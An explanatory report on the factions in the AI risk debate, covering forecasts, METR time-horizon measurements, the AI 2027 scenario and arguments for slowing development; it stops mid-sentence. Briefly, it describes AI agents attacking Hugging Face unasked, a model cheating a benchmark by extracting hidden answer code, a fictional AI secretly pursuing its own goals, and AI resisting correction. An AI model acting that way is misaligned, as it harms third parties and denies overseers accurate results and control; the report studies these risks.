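# The camps in the debate over AI risk and the pace of AI progress

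## Who the camps are and what they disagree about

The debate over AI risk and the pace of AI progress is about how soon machines might match or surpass people at intellectual work, how much harm could follow, and whether governments should slow the companies trying to build them. Before 2023 it took place mostly on internet forums and at academic conferences. By September 2026 it had reached the White House, and rival groups were putting tens of millions of dollars into it for the US midterm elections, according to Xataka's *Racionalistas, altruistas eficaces y aceleracionistas*.

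People in the debate over AI risk and the pace of AI progress disagree about more than one thing, and they often mean different things by the same words. News coverage often presents the debate as a contest between "doomers" and "optimists".

### The terms

Most of the systems in dispute are large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Developers first train an LLM to predict the next piece of text, then usually train it further to follow instructions and complete tasks. Several of the companies aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled humans at most intellectual work, though definitions differ. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans" at most economically valuable work. The journalist Karen Hao quotes this wording in Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI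 & the “Quasi-Religious” Push*. She reads it as an open statement that the company wants to automate jobs, and she denies that the concept of AGI has a scientific basis. A system could pass every test that researchers set and still not meet OpenAI's definition, because it could not do a person's job.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. A timeline is a person's forecast of when AGI or another milestone will arrive, so someone with "short timelines" expects it soon. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future.

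P(doom), which began as forum slang, is a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. People's figures are hard to compare. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, a 2026 conference paper by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, reprints a list that runs from 0% for Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, to over 95% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who has warned about AI for two decades. The paper presents these figures as the chance of extinction after humans lose control of superintelligence. But the 10–25% it gives for Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, includes deliberate misuse. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field listed at 50%, said in a single session in 2024 that his estimate was above 50% on his own reasoning and 10–20% once he allowed for what other people think. The researcher Paul Christiano's 50% was his estimate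 of the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance of extinction at about 20%.

### Three questions under one label

Calling someone a doomer or an optimist conflates three questions: how fast AI will advance, how dangerous it is, and what people should do about it. An answer to one does not settle the others.

People who say that nobody need worry about extinction hold that view for quite different reasons, according to *Three camps in AI x-risk discussions*, a post on an effective altruism forum. Some think that dangerous AI is very far away. Some expect it to arrive gradually enough for society to adjust. Others think that control will be easy, or that every proposed remedy is worse than the risk, and a few would not much mind if machines took over. The post reports that people who do worry also disagree with one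 another. Their P(doom) ranges from below 0.1% to above 90%, and some want AGI research to press ahead because they think researchers need more advanced systems to learn how to align them.

Yglesias (2024), in *What the AI debate is really about*, made a related complaint about the word "optimist". He argued that most people called optimists are really skeptics about superintelligence. In his view, they expect AI to be another product of the technology industry, and they like or dislike it about as much as they do the industry's other products.

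Each row of the table gives the usual view in one camp, though individuals differ. "Frontier" AI means the most capable systems at a given time.

| Camp | How fast? | How dangerous? | What to do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term AGI forecasters | AGI within roughly a decade | Anything from manageable to catastrophic | No shared policy |
| Slowdown advocates | Usually fast | Extinction or permanent loss of control is a real possibility | Slow, pause or ban frontier development |
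| AI ethicists | Talk of imminent AGI is mostly hype | Harm is already here: bias, surveillance, exploited workers | Hold companies to account for present uses |
| Builders | Usually fast | Disputed; many company heads say serious but solvable | Keep building, with safeguards; several now favor a slower pace |
| Accelerationists | Fast, if governments stay out of the way | Extinction is a fantasy; delay costs lives | Build as fast as possible, with little regulation |
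| LLM skeptics | Language models will not lead to AGI | Divided | Divided |
| Normal-technology view | Large effects, spread over decades | Serious, as with earlier technologies | Govern it by ordinary means |

The camps overlap because their names refer to different kinds of positions. "Near-term forecaster" describes only the date someone predicts. Slowdown advocates and accelerationists disagree about policy but mostly share a forecast. LLM skeptics take a position on a technical question and may hold any view about regulation.

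### How the sides formed

The people who worry most about superintelligence started out as enthusiasts for it. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, begins their story around 1995 on a mailing list called the Extropians, where the teenage Yudkowsky wanted superhuman AI as soon as possible. He later came to fear it, and his blog grew into LessWrong, a forum that took AGI seriously when few others did. Money came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Its largest funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), has directed more than $530 million to AI risk since 2016. (Justen's own employer takes money from that funder, as he discloses.)

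Research on bias and fairness in AI developed separately, starting in the mid-2010s. In 2020 Google dismissed Timnit Gebru, a co-leader of its AI ethics team, in a conflict over a paper about the dangers of ever-larger language models. The paper came out in 2021, and both ethicists and LLM skeptics adopted a phrase from its title, "stochastic parrots", as a slogan.

The argument became public after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Elon Musk signed it, but Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) noted that month that the heads of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had not. Two months later the chiefs of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global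 priority. Ethicists objected that speculation was drawing attention away from present harms. Effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", pushed in the opposite direction, toward faster progress. According to Xataka, anonymous Twitter accounts had launched it in 2022 as a parody of effective altruism.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Two of the directors who voted against him had ties to effective altruism. He returned within five days, and accelerationists came to use the episode as an example of what safety advocates do with power.

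Two rival essays from April 2025 became the standard texts in the argument over the speed of AI progress. *AI 2027*, by a group of forecasters, is a scenario of runaway progress. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet and rejected the view that it is something like a separate species. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) later discussed why a middle ground between the two is so hard to find.

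Most recently, in September 2026, Dario Amodei published a plan for slowing AI development worldwide after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Altman agreed that the pace should slow, Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and President Trump refused, according to a New York Times guide to the camps that Business Standard ran as *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*.

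### Maps of the debate

The published maps disagree with one another largely because their makers sort by different things.

*The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public*, a 2023 LessWrong post, argues that the public is confused because it expects two sides when there are three. "Doomers" such as Yudkowsky fear the end of the world. "Boosters" such as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen fear that regulation will deprive humanity of AI's benefits. "Realists" such as Gebru and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell fear what powerful people will do with AI. Any two of these camps agree on some issue against the third. Doomers and realists both accuse boosters of playing down the risks. Realists and boosters both think that talk of extinction is a distraction. Boosters and doomers both think AGI could be a few years away, which realists doubt.

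The writer's example was that year's Munk Debate, in which the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat. LeCun and Mitchell opposed them as a team but made different arguments. LeCun said that AI would bring enormous benefits and that engineers would solve its risks. Mitchell doubted that AI could threaten humanity's existence in the near term, and worried about lost jobs and disinformation.

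The post explains well why such debates are hard to follow, but readers noticed a major omission. Its scheme has no place for Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who all call AI dangerous and also build it. One commenter suggested separate scales for fear of extinction and fear of concentrated power, since Bengio is high on both. The writer conceded that the post had confused positions with people. Mitchell, for example, had said in an interview that existential risk was possible but mattered less to her than other problems.

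Schneier and Sanders (2023), in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, sort the camps by vocabulary. Their "doomsayers" talk about safety, their "reformers" about ethics or integrity, and their "warriors" about national security and competition with China. This helps in reading policy papers, because an author's choice of words often reveals their allies. The scheme is also openly partisan, since Schneier and Sanders side with the reformers and suspect the other factions of serving money or power. They made a judgment about Altman's motives when they put him among the warriors because the rules he wanted would burden smaller rivals, though his signature on the extinction statement would have placed him among the doomsayers.

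Amadori and colleagues sort the camps by the outcome they predict. Under the "dominance doctrine", whoever first builds superintelligence gains a decisive military and economic advantage over everyone else. Under the "extinction doctrine", humanity loses control of superintelligence, and under the "replacement doctrine", AI takes over much human work while states and economies carry on. The scheme fits the outlook of the researchers' employers, ControlAI and Conjecture, which favor restricting AI. The first two doctrines assume superintelligence is coming, probably soon, so the replacement doctrine groups everyone who doubts this with people who expect near-total unemployment. The harms discussed in the paper do not include biased algorithms, the ethicists' founding concern. But the paper does show, as the LessWrong map does not, that a government that believes in the dominance doctrine has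 a reason to race even if it also fears the result.

By September 2026, newspapers were sorting the camps mostly by policy. The New York Times grouped executives by whether they would slow AI development or speed it up, with categories for those in the middle and those who had shifted. It grouped politicians by whether they would regulate AI. A guide from the news agency AFP, carried by The Standard of Hong Kong, placed large companies in a cautious middle between doomers and accelerationists. Xataka's tribes were rationalists (the LessWrong community), effective altruists and accelerationists. None of these guides gives the ethicists a group of their own, though they were one of the three sides in both maps of 2023. This is partly because the Times covered only executives and politicians, and present harms do come up among the politicians, as with Senator Dick Durbin's hearings on chatbots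 and children. Still, a reader who relied on the 2026 guides would not learn that an organized body of critics thinks the whole debate is about the wrong dangers.

Justen instead counts people as a camp only if they share events, funders and forums as well as beliefs. The ethicists meet this test, but the normal-technology view does not, however many people cite it, because nobody runs conferences or lobbies for it.

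### Amodei and LeCun

Amodei does not fit on a line from doomer to optimist, because he holds views from both ends. AFP names him as the best representative of the doomers inside the industry. Justen traces links between Anthropic and effective altruism, and reports that the safety movement is itself split over the company. Some see it as the cautious competitor that might save the day, others as a hypocrite. Amodei also builds AI, and his company was heading for a stock-market listing when he called for a slowdown. Amadori and colleagues cite him under all three of their doctrines: for the advantage that a lead in AI could bring, for his P(doom), and for an essay in which AI cures most diseases and doubles the human lifespan. His position is coherent, whether or not it is wise. He expects very fast progress, thinks it could go very well or very badly, and wants to keep building, but at a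 slower pace that others also observe.

LeCun is also misplaced on the line, but in a different way. He shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Hinton and Bengio, and has spent years dismissing their warnings, so AFP lists him with the accelerationists, next to Andreessen and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. That grouping is right about his view of the danger but misleading about his forecast. The LessWrong post classes him as a booster, a group it describes as thinking AGI may be close, yet Amadori and colleagues cite him, among others, for the view that scaling up current methods will not produce AGI. Gary Marcus, another prominent LLM skeptic, agrees with him about scaling, but the same LessWrong post counts Marcus as a realist worried about the power of those who control AI.

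### Names and insults

Most people who use the word "doomer" mean it as an insult. It predates the AI debate. In the 2000s, people on forums about the end of cheap oil used it for those who expected society to collapse, and it later became a meme about despairing young men. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, speaks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", and Huang complained of a "doomer narrative" in an interview quoted in The Indian Express' *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much*. AFP uses the word as a plain heading. The word is also inaccurate, since few of the people it is aimed at think humanity is doomed. Yglesias points out that nobody calls advocates of utility regulation "electricity doomers".

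Accelerationists also call their opponents a "cult". Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of 2023, as quoted in Prospect, accuses people who worry about the pace of AI of a "nihilistic wish" for more suffering and death. He also attacks "tech ethics" and "trust and safety" in it, so the ethicists get the same abuse as the people they accuse of distracting the public. "Booster" and "dismisser" are milder put-downs. "Realist" and "reformer" flatter the people they describe, and a reader of the LessWrong post objected to "realist" for that reason.

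Supporters of "e/acc" chose that name themselves. "AI safety" once referred to practical matters such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing, as ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia* explains, but now often implies concern about catastrophe. Narayanan rejects the label "AI skeptic" in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* because he expects a transformation perhaps as large as electrification. Watters (2026), a critic of AI in education, objected to the rhetoric of the word "normal" in her November talk *Refusing "Normal Technology"*.

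## Forecasters who expect AGI within a few years

People who expect AGI within a few years include company heads, independent researchers and bloggers, and some of them dread what they predict. Most of them extrapolate from the length of the tasks that AI systems can finish on their own, which has grown exponentially since 2019. The money and computing power behind that growth are still increasing. If it continues at close to its past rate, AI will complete month-long projects in 2027 or 2028. The forecasters expect AI that can carry out long research projects to speed up AI research itself, and so to gain the abilities it still lacks for AGI.

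*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) gives the forecasters some support on the inputs to AI progress. The researchers hold that trends in computing power result from the economics of hardware, that investors are making informed bets with their own money, and that AI performance has improved regularly as training has scaled up. Language models wrote most of the first draft of this report for the RAND Corporation, and the researchers checked and revised it. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the recent acceleration. If they are right, progress would slow when spending stops growing, which puts the forecast at risk.

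### How METR measures a time horizon

The trend comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), reasoning that AI agents fail more from trouble stringing many actions together than from lack of knowledge. The longer a task takes a person, the less likely an AI agent is to finish it.

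METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR assembles tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task, or uses expert estimates where it has no reliable human times. Each AI agent attempts each task six times.

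METR next fits a curve to the agent's results. The curve is a logistic regression on the logarithm of human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes it. If *t* is the time a person needs and *h* is the agent's horizon, it has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is exactly one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. It measures the difficulty of a task. It does not say how long an AI can work unattended, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The human times also come from people new to the project, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer.

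| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5–66 hours |

The first four rows come from the enlarged set of 228 tasks that METR (2026) released in January, and the last comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). METR corrected a statistical mistake in March, so its current values differ somewhat from the January ones. In May it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more.

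The estimated doubling time of the horizon depends on the starting year. METR's January figures give 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on November 20, has much longer tasks. According to The Information's account of the update, as relayed by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

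### From a working day to a working month

A working month is about 167 hours, so going from 16-hour tasks to month-long ones takes about 3.4 doublings (log₂(167/16)). Counting from May 2026, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, AI would reach month-long tasks around March 2027 if the doubling time is 89 days, July 2027 if it is four months, and May 2028 if it is seven months. Starting instead from Astra's release in September 2026, with a 40-hour horizon and a doubling time of 3.6 months, gives April 2027. Because the choice of doubling time moves the date by little more than a year, forecasters who disagree about the rate can still agree that the milestone is close.

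A second measure suggests a similar rate. The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a report on the Russian site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Naam notes that among the models METR has tested, a five-point rise in the index has corresponded to one doubling of the horizon at 80% success. At that ratio, 14 points a year implies a doubling about every 4.3 months, and 16.4 points implies one about every 3.7 months. The two measures are not fully independent, because both rely on tests that a computer can score.

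### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is the best-known forecast built on this trend. In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain trains AI agents to do AI research. Chinese spies steal one of its models early in 2027. By March the company has AI that outperforms the best human programmers, and by September it has AI that outperforms its human researchers and secretly pursues its own goals. An employee leaks the evidence, and a committee of company executives and government officials must decide whether to continue. In one ending, the committee continues in order to stay ahead of China, and AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down and rebuilds its AI so that people can monitor it, and a small group of people ends up controlling superintelligence.

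*AI 2027* presents 2027 as a plausible date for "strong AGI", earlier than its authors' median forecasts. At publication, the medians were 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for both Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, according to Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which they wrote with Narayanan and Kapoor later in 2025. By then, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2030, Lifland's to 2035 and Larsen's to 2033, because of events and improvements to their model. The essay defines strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt, act on its own and coordinate at least as well as top humans, at virtually any task a person could do remotely.

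In early 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland graded the scenario and found that events had moved at about 65% of the predicted speed. At that pace, the superhuman programmer predicted for March 2027 would arrive about a year late. The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that benchmark scores and data-center construction account for most of the 65%. The grade was only 17% for how much AI speeds up AI research, the quantity that matters most to the scenario. Kokotajlo replied that this grade was low mainly because he and his colleagues had overestimated the speed-up in early 2025. Their estimate for the end of that year was about what they had assumed for the beginning, but he said the speed-up had grown at close to the rate they expected. His reply is reasonable, but Lifland acknowledged that nobody can observe the speed-up directly and that their figure was "more of an educated guess". AI companies'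 revenue, which anyone can check, had overtaken the scenario's prediction by the spring.

In November 2026 Kokotajlo returned to his original date. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him as writing that "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". The main new evidence was a METR report that AI was helping Anthropic develop AI roughly twice as fast as before, though Anthropic had redacted much of the data. The blogger thezvi, who is in the same camp, disagreed in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He put the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and warned against treating superintelligence that year as the baseline. Kokotajlo was responding to evidence when he moved his forecast two years later and then back within twenty months, but shifts that large warrant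 wide error bars on his dates.

### Slower forecasts and their definitions

Larger groups of experts give later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) contains the panel's latest dates. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed thousands of published AI researchers in 2023. Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit forecasts; its dates here are from July 2026.

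| Forecast | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* authors, later in 2025 | AI at least matches top humans at virtually all remote work | 2030, 2033, 2035 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a set of tests in conversation, reading, mathematics and a video game | 2028 |
| Metaculus, "general AI" | One system passes harder tests, including a long conversation test and assembling a model car | 2032 |
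| LEAP experts | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters | The same | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, "high-level machine intelligence" | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, "full automation of labor" | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |

The LEAP dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert put the chance of that at 80%, so dates without the assumption would be later.

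Wording alone can move these forecasts by decades. Researchers in the AI Impacts survey expected machines to be better than people at every task in 2047 but at every occupation only in 2116, although an occupation consists of tasks. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date partly to the time it takes to deploy technology. But respondents were told to consider feasibility rather than adoption in both cases, so much of the 69-year gap probably comes from the phrasing. Sarma and colleagues also report that a change of framing shifts the median by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. By the loosest definitions, AGI may already exist. When OpenAI launched Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day look back on it as the first AGI, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The ARC Prize Foundation, whose puzzles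 Astra had just solved, responded that a top score on them does not prove AGI.

Definitions do not explain the whole gap, though. *AI 2027* uses a standard about as demanding as LEAP's, since both exclude physical work and require performance at or near the top of the human range. Its dates were still 15 to 20 years earlier than the LEAP experts' date, and Kokotajlo has since moved his date forward. Sarma and colleagues likewise find wide disagreement about dates even among coworkers with similar training and the same evidence.

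### Objections to the trend

Critics object to the 50% bar because an employee who failed half of their assignments would not keep the job. A stricter bar gives a much shorter horizon. On METR's original tasks, GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%, according to the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform*, by tdo (2025). METR answers that the two horizons have grown at similar rates. If so, requiring 80% success delays each milestone by about two and a half doublings, or ten months at a doubling time of four months, but does not change the trend. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. It also points out that a 50% horizon does not mean a model has a 50% chance of success on every task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at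 about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

The objection about tidy tasks is more serious, and METR concedes much of it. Its tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs involve other people and results that are hard to score. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge their work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

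Data from inside AI companies suggest that agents can reliably complete only much shorter tasks than METR's trend implies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Naam estimates from such data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating METR's trend to current models gives task lengths 33 times as long as his estimate for OpenAI and 41 times as long as his estimate for Google.

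A forecaster can reply that 33-fold is only five doublings, or less than two years at four months each. Naam accepts the arithmetic but denies that agents are improving that fast at real work. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. OpenAI's data support the forecasters more at lower success rates. Agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the length of task they could complete at that modest success rate more than doubled in seven months. Agents seem to be improving quickly on long jobs that they used to fail while remaining unreliable on short ones. METR's answer about the 50% bar may therefore not hold outside its tests. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed the kinds of work they give agents as the agents improved, which makes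 any trend in these figures uncertain.

Models also do poorly on tests that call for judgment. For its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The research firm SemiAnalysis gave agents realistic tasks in 11 fields, with up to eight hours per task, and the best agent completed 12%, as Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports. No model completed any of the legal tasks, though SemiAnalysis says that safety filters lowered some scores. These results do little to undermine the forecast that AI will complete month-long software tasks, but they weaken the inference from those tasks to AGI. Second Thoughts'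 *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* had already argued in 2025 that METR's study was of little use for predicting when AI could replace most workers.

METR's tests also ran short of hard tasks. To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks that a model fails, and by early 2026 the best models were solving some of the hardest it had. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 therefore runs from 5 to 66 hours, and METR calls any value above 16 hours on that set unreliable. Only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times. In June, METR (2026) also found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model cheated by exploiting flaws in the test, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The longer tasks in the November update address part of these problems, and the exponential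 trend still held with them.

Extrapolation itself is also uncertain. METR found that an exponential curve fitted its data through March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and it saw no sign of slowing. But a curve that will later flatten looks exponential at first, so we cannot tell from a good fit how long the growth will last. The measured rate also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR changed its task set and the way it ran the tests in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Some sources of growth will also run out, since companies have been putting a rising share of their computing power into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, and that share cannot rise forever.

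### How earlier forecasts turned out

Predictions of imminent AGI have a poor record. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able within twenty years to do any work a man can do. Forecasters who expected fast progress have done better in the past few years. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on a standard programming benchmark by the end of August 2025, when the best models scored about 75%. It also projected, on an accelerating curve, that the 80% time horizon (the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes 80% of the time) would reach four hours by the end of that year. When GPT-5 reached only 25 minutes in August, a commenter on tdo's thread called this strong evidence against the curve and could not see how any model would reach four hours by the end of the year. None did, but according to Naam, Claude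 Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026, a few months later than predicted.

Forecasters who expect slower progress have made larger errors in the opposite direction. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave AI about a 2% chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it about 9%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind achieved it in July 2025. The institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress. The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence in AI Impacts' surveys moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus forecasts for AGI went from about 50 years away to about five.

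However, most of the predictions whose dates have passed concern benchmarks, and the camps disagree less about benchmarks than their AGI dates suggest. In a joint essay in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with Kokotajlo and his *AI 2027* coauthors that AI might match or beat human experts on nearly all existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. They also agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, a view Kokotajlo has since given up. Nobody can score the AGI forecasts yet, and Kokotajlo's date will be the first to arrive.

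## Those who want AI development slowed or stopped

Many people who want frontier AI slowed or stopped expect AGI soon, but their argument does not depend on when it arrives. They think companies are on course to build AI more capable than people before anyone knows how to control it. Some want a worldwide halt that could last decades. Others, including some of the companies' leaders, want to keep building at a slower pace.

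### The argument

The argument has five premises:

1. People can build AI that is more capable than humans.
2. Nobody knows how to give such a system the intended goals reliably.
3. A capable system with other goals would resist correction.
4. The first serious failure may be irreversible.
5. Competition stops any single developer from waiting.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Their paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) explains why developers cannot simply write the goals they want into a model. Training adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers or more inside the model, and nobody understands those numbers well enough to install a goal or to predict how the model will act in unfamiliar situations. They add that companies still fail at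 much easier tasks, such as stopping users from tricking a model into giving forbidden answers.

The premise about resistance draws on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "instrumental convergence thesis" of 2012. Bostrom argued that systems with very different goals will usually do better if they stay switched on, keep their current goals and gain resources. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom, traces the threat in his argument to a rapid rise to superintelligence combined with unpredictable goals. Such a system might kill people to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing something else, and nobody would get a second try.

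AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Each does better by racing, whatever the others do, but all might be safer if they all slowed down.

The conclusion that AI itself might end humanity depends on the premises about goals and resistance. Without them, advanced AI is a dangerous tool, and people can try to control whoever uses it. Advocates will not rely on trial and error, which is how engineers made aircraft safe, because they believe the harm could be irreversible. Competition affects the remedy more than the danger, because nobody would need a law or a treaty if each developer could wait without falling behind.

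Opponents reject different premises. LLM skeptics doubt that current methods can produce AI more capable than people. Amodei accepts much of the argument but believes that careful developers can build AI safely. LeCun denies that a capable machine would resist human control, because he thinks the drive to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence. Holders of the normal-technology view expect AI to spread slowly enough for people to catch and correct its failures. Hardly anyone denies that the companies are racing, but accelerationists see this as a reason to try to win. Many AI ethicists consider the whole discussion a distraction from present harms.

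A person can also favor delay without accepting the premises about goals and resistance. The economics blogger Noah Smith sees a substantial chance that AI will kill most people within a decade or two by designing viruses. He thinks it may matter little whether a cult, a suicidal individual or the AI itself releases them.

### A worldwide halt

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with methods at all like today's would kill everyone, so governments should ban its development everywhere. Bostrom (2026) writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that they seem to favor eventually building superintelligence after a very long delay, and that they suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to guide the transition.

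Scher and colleagues turned the demand for a halt into a draft treaty, led by the United States and China. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations as the ban would allow. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could hold more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities.

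The treaty would also restrict research, because a limit on computing power alone would soon become less effective. The number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, in just over two years a training run at the limit could produce a model that would take ten times as many operations today. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to keep the limit effective. They would lift the restrictions only after certain conditions were met, such as a record of solving alignment problems over several years.

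They argue against waiting for clearer signs of danger because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. They add that once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments must control its use as well as the training of new ones. They concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and that it would mean giving up the American lead in AI as well as benefits from the technology.

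### Caution without certainty

Hinton and Bengio argue from the size of the possible loss, without claiming to know that superintelligence would kill everyone. In 2023 Bengio put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20%, similar to the estimate Hinton gives after taking other people's views into account. A passenger would refuse to board an aircraft with a 10% chance of crashing, without needing proof that it would crash. Scher and colleagues use the same reasoning to reach readers who find Yudkowsky too certain, and note that societies already take strict precautions against far less likely disasters, as in the nuclear industry.

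Such estimates are common among researchers. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. These are opinions about a technology that does not exist yet, and respondents may not have thought hard about the number. A 10% risk could justify strict licensing, a short pause or a ban, depending on how much each would reduce the risk and what drawbacks it would have.

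### Pacing from inside the companies

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

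He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

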